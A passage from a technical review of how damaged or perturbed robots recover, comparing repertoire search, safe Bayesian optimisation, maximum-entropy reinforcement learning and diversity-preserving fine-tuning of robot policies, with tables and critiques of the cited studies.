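The first two columns imply that a robot using the Gaussian-process search ended about 0.02 below one that did not adapt, and that the share of tasks in which it was left with a very poor gait was about 10 percentage points higher. Searching can therefore do harm when the robot can't start again. But Kim built this baseline for the experiment and does not present it as a reproduction of the original method. It searched the same 24 gaits, not thousands, and always used all ten trials, even after poor results.

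Kim's method also had more information about the damage. Its model was trained on the same three kinds of damage in the robot's other three legs, and it took the kind of damage and the affected leg as inputs. The Gaussian-process search had neither this training nor these inputs. After the loss of all or part of a leg, Kim's method stopped after a single trial in 50 of 72 tasks, so much of its gain in those tests may have come from a good first prediction rather than from the trials.

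When a leg locked in place, the original gait still worked fairly well, and Kim's method found a final gait that was 0.098 better. But the average quality including the trials was 0.035 lower than if the robot had never searched, though this difference is small enough to be due to chance.

All 24 candidates were variations on the best gait for an undamaged robot, so the study is more informative about how to choose among gaits than about how different they should be. It also includes no results from a physical robot.

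### Errors in the simulator

Errors in the simulator carry over into a repertoire built with it. The fastest gaits stored by Cully and colleagues reached about 0.40 m/s in simulation, but the undamaged physical robot reached only 0.32 m/s, after a search that took a median of three trials. The Gaussian process treats simulator errors the same way as damage, because both make the measured speed differ from the simulated one.

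A damaged robot can recover by correcting the simulator's predictions only if some stored gait still works. In simulated tests, robots with a missing leg used a repertoire built on flat ground to walk faster than 0.2 m/s on slopes of up to 10 degrees, usually within 15 trials. On steeper slopes they were slower and needed more trials. Cully and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simple form of the gaits, none of which could keep the legs vertical on a slope.

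If the damage is known exactly, a robot can plan a new gait for its changed body without physical trials. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (Farghdani and Chhabra, 2025) does this for a six-legged robot with one or two legs missing. The method picks an order of steps that keeps at least three legs on the ground, then improves the leg movements with about 1,800 simulated walks. It needs no stored behaviours, but it takes up to an hour and assumes that a partly damaged leg is useless.

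With one pair of legs missing, the physical robot moved 1.5 cm in ten seconds before it changed gait and 53 cm afterwards. In two other conditions, it fell over before the change but could walk afterwards. It still travelled slightly less far and turned more than the simulator predicted, which Farghdani and Chhabra attribute to causes such as simplified friction and looseness in the joints. A planner that never tests its gait on the robot cannot correct these errors, but even a few trials would reveal them.

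### Falls, wear and unsafe trials

In their experiments, Cully and colleagues counted impossible distance readings as zero, because a robot that flipped over could produce a meaningless reading. The search therefore scored a fall the same as a very slow gait. But a fall might break a second leg, and the robot would then have to continue its search using results from earlier trials that no longer matched its body.

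Trials can also wear out a robot. When the robot arm searched without a repertoire, its random postures often made it collide with itself, and hundreds of collisions would have damaged the gears. Cully and colleagues therefore checked these postures in a simulator that included the damage. They did not need to check the repertoire this way, because none of its postures caused a collision on the undamaged arm.

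A stored gait that was safe before damage may be unsafe afterwards. *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, 2016) tested this on a simulation of the iCub, a fragile humanoid robot that costs about €250,000. The robot had to crawl with locked or bent joints, and a trial counted as unsafe if the robot's limbs hit the ground too hard. With the original method, about 29 out of 30 trials were unsafe, and so were the gaits it finally chose.

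Papaspyros and colleagues added a second Gaussian process to predict these forces. Their search multiplies the improvement expected from a gait by the probability that the gait is safe. A gait with an expected improvement of 0.10 and a 20% chance of being safe scores 0.02, which is lower than the 0.036 for a gait with an expected improvement of 0.04 and a 90% chance. This search reduced the median number of unsafe trials to below 10 for three kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth. The robot also found faster safe gaits than with the original method. But even ten hard impacts could be too many for an expensive robot.

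Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, use a stricter rule that rejects risky policies altogether. They build the repertoire under several simulated conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and record each policy's worst safety score. On the real robot, one Gaussian process predicts reward and another predicts safety. The robot may try a policy only if

$$\mu_c(x) - \kappa\,\sigma_c(x) \ge \lambda$$

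where $\mu_c$ is the predicted safety score, $\sigma_c$ is its uncertainty and $\lambda$ is the lowest acceptable score. Among the policies that pass, the robot picks the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward. In a simulated landing task, the craft had to hover at 100 metres without ever dropping below 40. It began at around 200 metres, where the model was more confident of its safety, and moved lower as it learned.

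Kaushik and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm that hit a hockey puck towards a target near the edge of a table. The arm was undamaged but had no information about how slippery the table was. A violation occurred when the puck came too close to the edge. Each method had 15 trials, and the results table gives averages over eight repeats.

| Method | Violations in 15 trials | Best reward before a violation (maximum 1) |
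|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.97 |
| Without learning about safety from real trials | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| Repertoire built for one level of friction | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| No repertoire, with a learned safety model | 0.72 | 0.43 |

Most of the violations came from relying on the simulator's safety scores or on a repertoire built for a single condition. The search without a repertoire was fairly safe but rarely got the puck close to the target. A repertoire can therefore help a robot find a good policy without much risk, as long as the robot keeps checking the stored safety scores against what happens.

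The safety rule limits the risk of each trial but not of the whole search. If the model's uncertainty is accurate, setting $\kappa$ to 2 keeps the chance of a violation below about 2.3% per trial. Over 15 independent trials at that limit, the chance of at least one violation would be 29%. That risk may be acceptable if a violation means a misplaced puck, but not if it means a fall that destroys the robot. The uncertainty estimates may also be wrong after damage, because the model was trained only on data from the undamaged robot under various conditions.

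The gait a robot adopts after damage can also strain its body over time. Zhang measured how much the soft robots stretched and found that their recovered gaits increased the strain slightly on average. When Zhang allowed only gaits that strained the robot no more than its original gait did after the damage, the robots kept just under half of their average gain.

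## Whether varied behaviour makes a single policy sturdier

A policy that kept working after a change would need no trials, so it would avoid the falls and wear that a search can cause. Varied behaviour in training might produce such a policy, either because the agent acts somewhat randomly while it learns or because it explores widely.

### Paying for random actions

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for keeping actions random. Its objective is

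$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$ measures how random the policy is in state $s$. Entropy is 0 if the policy always takes the same action there, and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if it chooses evenly between two. Here $\alpha$ sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the aim as a high return with as much randomness as possible among similarly good actions. A widely used algorithm for this is soft actor-critic, to which SMERL adds distinct strategies.

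For a single choice, the best policy under this objective takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(r(a)/\alpha)$. In the forest, the left path is worth 0.82 and the right path 0.78. If the agent chooses between them once and does not act randomly afterwards, it takes the left path 60% of the time with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 98% of the time with $\alpha = 0.01$. A small bonus therefore preserves little variety, even when the paths are nearly equal.

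### Protection against changed rewards

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that the entropy bonus amounts to preparing for a worst case. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then replaces the reward $r$ with a different reward $\tilde r$. For a single decision, the adversary must satisfy

$$\log\sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-\tilde r(a)}{\alpha}\right) \le \frac{b}{\alpha}$$

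where $b$ is its budget. The lowest return it can force on the policy is then exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi) - b$$

The budget is the same for every policy, so maximising the entropy objective also maximises this worst-case return.

Eysenbach and Levine's example has two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. The table uses $\alpha = 1$ and a budget of 0.69.

| Policy | Original return | Entropy | Worst-case return |
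|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 0 | 1.31 |
| First action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Each action half the time | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

Against the first policy, the adversary can use almost its whole budget to lower the first action's reward. It can also raise the second action's reward freely, because the policy never takes that action. Against the second policy, any such increase would help the agent, so the adversary's best attack makes both actions worth 1.62. The randomness lowers the original return by 0.27 and raises the worst-case return by 0.31.

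Many of the rewards in this set don't change which action is best. For example, the adversary can raise both rewards by 0.3, but the first action remains better by the same amount. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the usual sets contain families of rewards that rank all policies identically. They keep one reward from each family, and report higher returns and smaller losses when the reward changes. The size of the original set is therefore a poor measure of the protection it gives.

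### Protection against changed dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine handle changed dynamics by converting them into changes of reward. Let $G$ be the return of an episode, $p$ the training dynamics and $\tilde p$ the changed dynamics. If all rewards are positive,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[G] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log G] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\Bigl[\sum_t \log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\tilde p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}\Bigr]$$

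The proof reweights each training trajectory by how likely it is under the changed dynamics. It then moves the logarithm inside the average, which can only lower the result (Jensen's inequality). The last term of the resulting bound is a sum over steps, so it works like a penalty on the reward, and the argument for changed rewards applies. This again gives an entropy bonus, this time in a lower bound on the worst-case return.

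The bound requires the agent to train on a more pessimistic reward,

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an episode. The logarithm makes low rewards count for more. The second term measures how unpredictable the next state is, which the agent can ignore only if all states are equally unpredictable. Eysenbach and Levine stress that training on the ordinary reward does not give this protection for that same reward. Their final formula also omits the adversary's budget, so it doesn't give a usable figure for the guaranteed return. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, include the budget in their own bounds.

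The adversary can make large changes in a few states or small ones in many, and the permitted total grows with the policy's entropy. But the measure of change depends on the ratio $p/\tilde p$, which is infinite if a step that was possible in training becomes impossible. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a solid tree across a path that the policy uses, however large the permitted total. In an example with normally distributed noise, Eysenbach and Levine found that the adversary must also make the dynamics noisier, because shifting the outcome alone counts as an infinite change. The theorem is therefore better suited to ground that becomes unpredictable than to obstacles.

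Ashlag and colleagues prove that no bonus based only on the policy and the original dynamics can exactly equal the worst-case return under changed dynamics. If every state has the same reward, no change in dynamics can affect the return, so the bonus would have to be zero for every policy.

### What random policies withstood

Although the theorem doesn't cover solid obstacles, Eysenbach and Levine tested one. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck to a goal, using the same code with $\alpha$ set to either 0.01 or 0.00001. They then placed an obstacle on the usual route and tested both policies without further training. The policy with the smaller $\alpha$ almost always hit the obstacle, while the more random policy often went around it.

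In another test, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most damaging position of the hole. Both kinds of policy succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. When Eysenbach and Levine instead moved the puck partway through an episode, only the policy with the largest $\alpha$ withstood the larger displacements.

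Maximum-entropy training also does more than add noise to a finished policy. In a navigation task, the trained policy moved precisely near penalised areas and more randomly elsewhere, and it often got round a new L-shaped obstacle. An ordinary policy with constant noise added also got round the obstacle, but it entered the penalised areas.

Their test of changed rewards is less informative. Maximum-entropy training already maximises the average of the worst-case reward, $r - \log\pi(a\mid s)$, so it is unsurprising that this training did best.

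### Jitter on a blocked path

Eysenbach and Levine attribute the puck result to the policy's many routes. Ashlag and colleagues argue that rewarding random actions usually produces small variations around one route, which a large obstacle can still block.

Suppose an agent on a forest path drifts sideways at random, with a standard deviation of 20 cm per step, and never corrects its course. After 12 steps, the standard deviation of its position is about 69 cm. At that point, it would avoid a rock that extends 50 cm to each side of the path 47% of the time, but it would avoid a fallen tree that extends 3 metres to each side less than once in 60,000 attempts. If there are two paths and the tree blocks only one, an agent that chooses between them by coin toss gets through half the time, however wide the tree is.

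The entropy bonus is larger for small random movements along a path than for a random choice between two paths. A single even choice between two paths adds 0.69 to the total entropy, while an even choice between two small movements on each of 20 steps adds 13.9. Maximum-entropy training can keep both paths, but the agent can get most of the bonus while following only one.

Ashlag and colleagues instead studied a bonus for the entropy of the visited states. An agent that divides its time evenly among 20 places on one path has a state entropy of $\log 20 \approx 3.0$. If it splits its time evenly between this path and another with 20 different places, the entropy rises to $\log 40 \approx 3.7$. Jitter within the original 20 places adds nothing.

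They compared policies trained with no bonus, with an action-entropy bonus, and with bonuses for both action and state entropy. They trained each method 25 times and made each bonus as large as possible without lowering the original return by more than 5%.

| Change at test time | Result |
|---|---|
| Long wall in a small grid world | State entropy clearly best |
| Wall between the puck and its goal | State entropy clearly best |
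| Goal moved in the grid world | State entropy best, action entropy second |
| Small obstacles scattered over the grid | Both bonuses helped, action entropy slightly ahead |

In a follow-up, Ashlag and colleagues tested whether the action noise was responsible. They took a policy trained with both bonuses and trained it for two million more steps with the state bonus alone. Its actions became much less random, but it handled the wall about as well as before. This is good evidence that covering several routes matters more than action noise when a large obstacle blocks the way.

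The two studies' puck results don't necessarily conflict. The studies used different training algorithms and put their obstacles in different places. The 5% limit may also have ruled out the large action-entropy bonus that Eysenbach and Levine's theory calls for. Ashlag and colleagues computed state entropy from the puck's position alone, and then blocked the puck. Like other choices of what should vary, this one may have favoured their method.

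Estimating state entropy requires several episodes at a time. With too few, the state bonus could leave a policy less robust than the action bonus did. If the estimate uses only one episode, the agent can earn the bonus by taking the longest route every time, which covers many states but gives the policy no alternative route. The return in the original environment hardly changed, so a designer would not notice the problem without testing the policy under a perturbation.

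A policy that covers several routes still has no information about which one is open, so the coin-tossing agent still fails half the time. Few-shot adaptation with two separate strategies would settle on the open path. If a policy's variety consists of random actions, turning off the randomness leaves it with only one behaviour. SMERL avoids this problem by using separate values of $z$.

Randomness can also do harm. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on robot controllers, includes an attack that makes a policy's actions more random, because small errors can build up into unstable forces or missed contacts. Ashlag and colleagues prove that either kind of entropy bonus can make the worst outcomes arbitrarily worse. For example, suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 10, while a risky one gives 121 with probability 0.9 and −990 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. An ordinary agent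 always takes the safe action. With $\alpha = 1$, a maximum-entropy agent takes the risky one 47.5% of the time, so it receives −990 in almost one episode in twenty.

### Wider experience in training

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found in *A Single Goal is All You Need* that a policy can become more robust without any reward for varied behaviour. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach a goal state without a reward function. A network learns to score states that followed an action higher than randomly chosen states, and the policy picks actions for which the goal scores highly.

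Liu and colleagues gave a simulated arm the same difficult goal, such as a peg in its hole, every time it collected experience. They compared this with practising goals that ranged from easy to hard. The single-goal agent learned first to move its hand, then to push the object, and later to pick it up, and it ended with a considerably higher success rate.

The robustness tests used two tasks, inserting a peg and putting a lid on a box. Each test moved the object by up to 5 cm along each of three axes, either at the start of an episode or partway through. The single-goal policy did better than the mixed-goal policy in three of the four tests. It handled changes at the start well, but was only somewhat robust to changes partway through.

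Liu and colleagues suggest that the single-goal agent had seen a wider range of states. It could also recover from mistakes, for instance by picking up a dropped peg. This experience would help after someone moves the peg, even if the agent knows only one way to insert it.

The evidence for distinct strategies is weaker. In a third task, moving a block between bins, one training run produced a policy that flicked the block across and another produced one that lifted it. A third policy chose between these methods depending on where the block started. Most of the reported variety was therefore between separate policies, and an agent using one of them could not draw on what the others had learned. Liu and colleagues also did not perturb this task.

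The comparison also does not isolate the effect of wider experience. The single-goal policies were already better at the original tasks, which could account for some of their lead after the objects moved. Further experiments changed the training goals or the design of the scoring network, but measured success only in the original environment. A better test of wider experience would compare policies that were equally successful before the change but were trained on different numbers of object positions. A test of distinct strategies would need policies with equal initial success and the same training positions, varying only the number of ways each policy could do the task.

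### Other uses of the word "robustness"

Islam and Huber (2025), in *Categorical Policies*, report improved robustness, by which they mean less variation in results between runs, for policies that choose a behaviour mode before each action. They trained policies on six simulated control tasks, with five runs per task. They motivate the design with an agent that runs out of liquid milk while making coffee and might switch to powdered milk if it could represent both options, but their experiments include no perturbations of this or any other kind.

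Low variation between runs is useful because a designer is less likely to end up with a bad policy. But it doesn't show that any of those policies is robust to perturbations, since five runs could all produce the same fragile gait. In this design, the network that produces the action receives only the chosen mode, not the state, so the modes have to encode the details of ordinary movement. A policy might need many modes to walk in one way, so the modes are not necessarily distinct strategies.

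Another measure of robustness is the drop in performance just after the environment changes. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an agent's last 20 episodes in one environment with its first 20 in the next. A penalty on policy complexity, which discourages the agent from tailoring its actions closely to each state, made this drop smaller. Strengthening the penalty also steadily lowered the performance the agent eventually reached in each environment, so the drop may have been smaller partly because performance was already lower before the change.

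### Action noise and retraining

Random actions can help an agent relearn a task after a change, even if they don't help it perform well immediately after the change. Policies for robot arms often choose each action from a normal distribution, whose standard deviation $\sigma$ tends to shrink during training. An agent with a very small $\sigma$ hardly ever tries anything new. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small $\sigma$ also makes training unstable. Under fairly mild conditions, the size of the updates grows at least in proportion to $1/\sigma$.

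Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated seven-jointed arm to reach target positions, then locked its base joint and continued training. In this second stage, some policies had an entropy bonus weighted at 0, 0.001 or 0.01. For others, the researchers reset $\sigma$ to its original value of 1 when the joint locked. Across 30 training runs, the reset led to much faster recovery, and the policies had largely solved the task after 100 rounds of training.

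They then ran one policy from each group on a physical arm, choosing the one with the median simulated reward after those 100 rounds. The score combines position and orientation errors and has a maximum of 0.1.

| Treatment after the joint locked | Average score over 50 targets |
|---|---|
| No entropy bonus | −0.013 |
| Bonus weight 0.001 | −0.012 |
| Bonus weight 0.01 | −0.009 |
| $\sigma$ reset to 1 | 0.045 |

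The small bonuses made almost no difference on the physical arm. The differences between the reset policy and the others were statistically significant across targets, but the physical test used only one policy per treatment, so it cannot show how much results would vary between training runs.

The noise helped the arm learn, but Grieco and colleagues turned it off for these tests, so it played no part in the final movements. The recovery also took far more experience than choosing among stored strategies. One hundred rounds amount to almost ten million simulated steps, all with the correct joint already locked in the simulator.

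## Whether large pre-trained robot policies benefit from keeping several strategies

Many recent robot policies are first trained to imitate human demonstrations. People do a task in different ways, so these policies may already include several strategies before reinforcement learning starts. In that case, the problem is keeping those strategies during reinforcement learning rather than creating them.

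A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of actions, so different starting noise can lead to different strategies. Many vision-language-action models also generate their actions from noise.

Engineers often fine-tune pre-trained robot policies by reinforcement learning, which raises their success rate but can discard strategies. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated arm must stand a peg upright. A diffusion policy trained to copy demonstrations grasped the peg from either side but succeeded only 14% of the time. Fine-tuning it with a common method raised its success rate to 100%, but the policy then always grasped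 the peg from the same side.

Li and colleagues found that successful runs became more varied during reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, but they measured gradual differences in movement instead of counting separate strategies. Their finding is also weaker when equal numbers of successes are compared. In sets of 64 successful runs, the effective number of behaviours rose from 3.13 before fine-tuning to 3.36 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Fine-tuning more clearly changed how often the policy succeeded, reducing the average number of attempts needed to collect 64 successes from 258 to 123.

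### The perturbations that large policies face

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models on 40 of these tasks under 22 perturbations, each at three levels of severity. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs without perturbations and 40% to 63% with them. The table shows how much of their original success the models kept on average under some of the perturbations.

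| Perturbation | Share of success kept |
|---|---|
| Part of the camera image covered | 33% |
| Errors in the measured position of the gripper | 39% |
| Motion blur | 46% |
| Delayed actions | 48% |
| Changed mass or friction of objects | 70% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 78% |

Several of the most damaging perturbations look like common-cause failures, which disable every strategy at once. If something covers part of the camera image, a robot that can reach for a mug from the left or the right may see too little to do either. Extra objects are the closest match to an obstacle that blocks one route, and they did the least damage of all 22 perturbations. Knowing another route may therefore prevent only a small share of failures.

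Li and colleagues used a related benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, to test whether rewarding a policy for succeeding in varied ways makes it more robust. The benchmark changes the object layout, camera angle, robot's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise.

### Rewarding variety among successful attempts

Their method, DRIVE, adds a bonus to ordinary fine-tuning:

1. **Repeat.** Run the policy eight times with the same instruction and starting conditions.
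2. **Record.** At each decision, store the model's internal representation of what the robot observes.
3. **Compare.** Measure the similarity of each pair of runs, allowing for differences in speed.
4. **Reward.** Give a bonus to the successful runs that differ most from the rest.

Let $d_i$ be 1 minus the average similarity of run $i$ to the other seven. DRIVE rescales this number among the successful runs,

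$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}$$

and adds a bonus of $\alpha\gamma^{L_i}\hat d_i$, where $L_i$ is the number of decisions in the run and $\alpha$ was between 0.02 and 0.10. Failed runs get no bonus. A further rule stops the rescaling from magnifying tiny differences.

Suppose three of the eight runs succeed, with $d_i$ of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.30. The rescaled values are 0, 0.2 and 1, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the bonuses before discounting are 0, 0.02 and 0.10. SMERL also withholds its diversity reward from poor attempts, but DRIVE has no input $z$ for selecting a strategy. Its single policy varies its behaviour at random.

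The tests also include no trials for choosing among strategies, so extra trials can't explain any gain. The results are therefore evidence about whether varied behaviour in training makes a single policy more robust.

### Whether the bonus changes which policies are best

Li and colleagues offer a proof that the bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It relies on a standard result about potential-based rewards. Give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over an episode of $L$ steps, the discounted additions sum to

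$$\gamma^{L}\Phi(s_L) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy cannot affect its starting state, so the additions don't change which policy is best.

DRIVE's potential is zero at the start but equals $\hat d_i$ at the end of a successful run. The sum is therefore $\gamma^{L}\hat d_i$, which depends on what the policy does. The proof would work if the process continued after the episode and later steps cancelled the bonus, but in practice the episode ends before that can happen.

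Suppose success gives a reward of 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and there is no discounting. A policy that always succeeds in the same way earns 1. A policy that succeeds 97% of the time, with an average $\hat d_i$ of 0.5, earns $0.97 \times 1.05 \approx 1.02$, so DRIVE's objective ranks it higher even though it fails more often. The possible drop in success rate is small, because even the most varied policy earns less than 1 if it succeeds less than about 91% of the time. But if the bonus did cancel, as the proof requires, it would not reward a fully trained policy for staying varied.

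### Results in simulation and on physical robots

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, with and without DRIVE. They tested the resulting policies on three simulated benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus, ManiSkill3 and RoboTwin 2.0. They also fine-tuned policies in a simulation that matched two physical robot arms, then used the policies to make the arms click a bell and press a stapler.

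| Policy | Success in training conditions | Success in changed conditions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, ordinary fine-tuning | 66.6% | 48.1% | 72% |
| π0, DRIVE | 69.3% | 53.4% | 77% |
| π0.5, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.9% | 71.1% | 83% |
| π0.5, DRIVE | 88.2% | 73.1% | 83% |
| Physical arms, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.0% | 64.0% | 83% |
| Physical arms, DRIVE | 82.0% | 75.0% | 91% |

DRIVE's policies succeeded more often in changed conditions in all three comparisons. For π0.5, however, the improvement was about the same with and without the changes. DRIVE made that policy better at the tasks, but when conditions changed, the policy kept nearly the same share of its success rate as it did without DRIVE.

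The gains for π0 ranged from 0.1 to 4.7 percentage points on the four groups of LIBERO-Plus tasks, and were 4.8 points on ManiSkill3 and 9.3 on RoboTwin 2.0. Each simulation result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to random variation between runs.

A simpler change to the training algorithm, PPO, achieved most of the gain for π0.5. PPO limits how far one update can raise the probability of an action. Relaxing this limit, without any diversity reward, gave 72.6% success in changed conditions, compared with 73.1% for DRIVE. Adding more noise during training lowered success to 70.1%, so random behaviour alone was not enough.

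The simulation results don't show whether DRIVE helps with every kind of perturbation, because Li and colleagues report LIBERO-Plus results by task group rather than by type of perturbation. They do report the physical tests by perturbation, and each figure below comes from 50 trials.

| Condition | Bell, ordinary | Bell, DRIVE | Stapler, ordinary | Stapler, DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 78% | 84% | 76% | 80% |
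| Extra objects | 60% | 76% | 64% | 74% |
| New tabletop background | 68% | 76% | 68% | 82% |
| New lighting | 64% | 66% | 60% | 76% |

DRIVE did better in every row, but its lead under new lighting was 16 points on the stapler and only 2 on the bell, or one extra success in 50 trials. Even a 16-point lead is less than two standard errors. The 11-point lead across all 300 trials in changed conditions is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials. These trials cannot show how much the result would vary if the policies were retrained.

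It is also unclear why knowing several ways to press a bell would help when the lighting changes, since new lighting doesn't block any of them. Varied training may have helped only by giving the robot wider experience. The experiments did not check whether the robot switched strategies after a change, so they don't show that having alternative strategies made it more robust.

Li and colleagues have good evidence that DRIVE's bonus does more than reward success. One control gave every successful run the same bonus. Another shuffled the bonuses among the successful runs in each group, so they no longer corresponded to differences in behaviour. Both controls performed worse overall than DRIVE on ManiSkill3 with π0.5. Rewarding variety in failed runs too also gave worse overall results.

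### Finding strategies that a robot can select

A robot trained with DRIVE cannot deliberately choose another strategy after a failure. Longhini and colleagues make this possible with Behavioral Mode Discovery, which adds an input $z$ to a diffusion policy already trained on demonstrations.

The method trains a second policy to choose the noise from which the diffusion policy generates its actions. This steering policy takes the state and $z$ as inputs and is trained with the same discriminator-based diversity reward that SMERL uses. For example, if one kind of noise leads the robot to grasp the left side of a peg and another leads it to grasp the right, the steering policy can learn to use different values of $z$ for the two sides.

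Training has two stages. The first uses only the diversity reward, to find the strategies before the task reward can favour one. Episodes start short and grow longer, because it is easier to keep a strategy recognisable for a few steps than for a whole task. The second stage adds the task reward, with a fixed weight on diversity. The discriminator has to keep learning in this stage. When Longhini and colleagues froze it and the steering policy, success on the peg task fell to zero.

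The table compares fine-tuning by steering with and without the diversity reward. A strategy counts as kept if it succeeds at least 80% of the time. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Possible strategies | Kept, ordinary | Kept, with discovery | Success, ordinary | Success, with discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a ball around an obstacle | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 98% | 100% |
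| Stand a peg upright | 2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 78% | 88% |
| Cross a table with obstacles | 24 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Walk to any of four goals | 4 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 100% | 97% |
| Do three kitchen jobs in any order | 24 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 99% | 82% |

Mode discovery kept more strategies in four of the five tasks, but it did not keep them all. On the obstacle table, the policy could reliably follow 20 of the 24 routes before fine-tuning, and it lost half of them even with mode discovery. When Longhini and colleagues instead updated the diffusion policy's own weights on the peg task, the policy kept only one side, even with the diversity reward.

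### What survived a locked joint

In the walking task, a four-legged robot called ANYmal succeeds by reaching any of four goals. Longhini and colleagues also changed the dynamics of this task, by locking one joint in one leg. With mode discovery, the robot reached the four goals in 2%, 92%, 79% and 98% of attempts. One strategy almost always failed while the other three still worked fairly well, as the case for learning several strategies requires.

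However, the set of strategies did not outperform ordinary fine-tuning. Without the diversity reward, the policy always went to one goal and succeeded 98% of the time. With the reward, overall success was 69%, because the robot chose among the four strategies at random. If it had first tried all four and kept the best, it would also have reached 98%.

That ordinary policy had trained with the joint locked, and the policy with mode discovery apparently had too. The test therefore shows which strategies the robot could keep while adapting to the damage, not how it would cope with unexpected damage. The four strategies were also four destinations, not necessarily four ways of walking. Mode discovery would have had a clear advantage if something had blocked the one goal the ordinary policy used, but the study did not test this.

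The researchers chose a fairly mild fault. When they locked the second joint of a leg instead, the robot fell immediately. They left such faults out of the study because no variety was left to preserve, but a single fault that defeats every strategy matters a great deal for a robot that relies on having alternatives.

### Strategies lost before fine-tuning begins

In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion policies can lose strategies while they are still copying demonstrations, so some strategies may already be missing when fine-tuning begins. In one task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block to turn it 180 degrees, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Every training batch contained equal numbers of demonstrations in each direction. Even so, ten separately trained policies pushed in their preferred direction 97.6% of the time on average, and eight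 never used the other direction in 50 runs.

The preferred direction varied between training runs. If both directions are equally likely, a set of five separately trained policies will include both about 94% of the time. Such a set can therefore contain both strategies even when each policy has only one.

The loss comes partly from how diffusion policies learn. Training mixes each demonstrated action with random noise and teaches the network to remove the noise. When the noise is strong, a clockwise push and an anticlockwise push can look almost the same, so the network learns to predict something close to their average. It should separate the two as the noise decreases, but a small bias towards one direction can decide the outcome before then. A denoiser calculated directly from the demonstrations produced both directions about equally, so diffusion itself doesn't make the loss inevitable.

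The proposed remedy changes training so that each batch's actions and noise values are paired to minimize the total distance between them. Suppose the actions are −1 for left and +1 for right, and the noise values are −0.8 and 0.6. Pairing −1 with −0.8 and +1 with 0.6 gives a total distance of 0.6, while the opposite pairing gives 3.4. Over many batches, the network can learn to map negative noise to left and positive noise to right.

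With this change, the policies pushed the block in their less common direction 35% of the time instead of 2.4%, and performed the task equally well. On two tasks with a physical humanoid robot, the policy went from always using the same arm to using each arm half the time. But its success rate fell from 75% to 60% at putting fruit on a plate and from 100% to 90% at putting a can in a bin. Each method had one training run.

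Zhang and colleagues argue that this variety makes policies more robust to changes such as new obstacles, but they did not test this claim. They evaluated policies only in situations where every demonstrated strategy was possible.

The benefit could be small if the policy keeps trying strategies that have become impossible. In a task with four ways of rotating a sign, the new training recovered one that the ordinary policy never used. The newly trained policy used it in 11% of runs and succeeded in 40% of those. If a perturbation ruled out the other three strategies and the policy kept trying each one at the same rate, it would succeed only about 4% of the time. More attempts would help, as would an input like $z$ that let the robot select the remaining strategy.

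### When several strategies are worth representing

Some tasks have few strategies to preserve. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, estimated how many distinct actions robot demonstrations contain for the same situation by grouping similar states and counting clusters among the actions that followed. The estimates were almost exactly right on four artificial tasks known to have 2, 4, 16 and 16 strategies.

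| Demonstrations | Estimated strategies per state, 10-step actions | 30-step actions |
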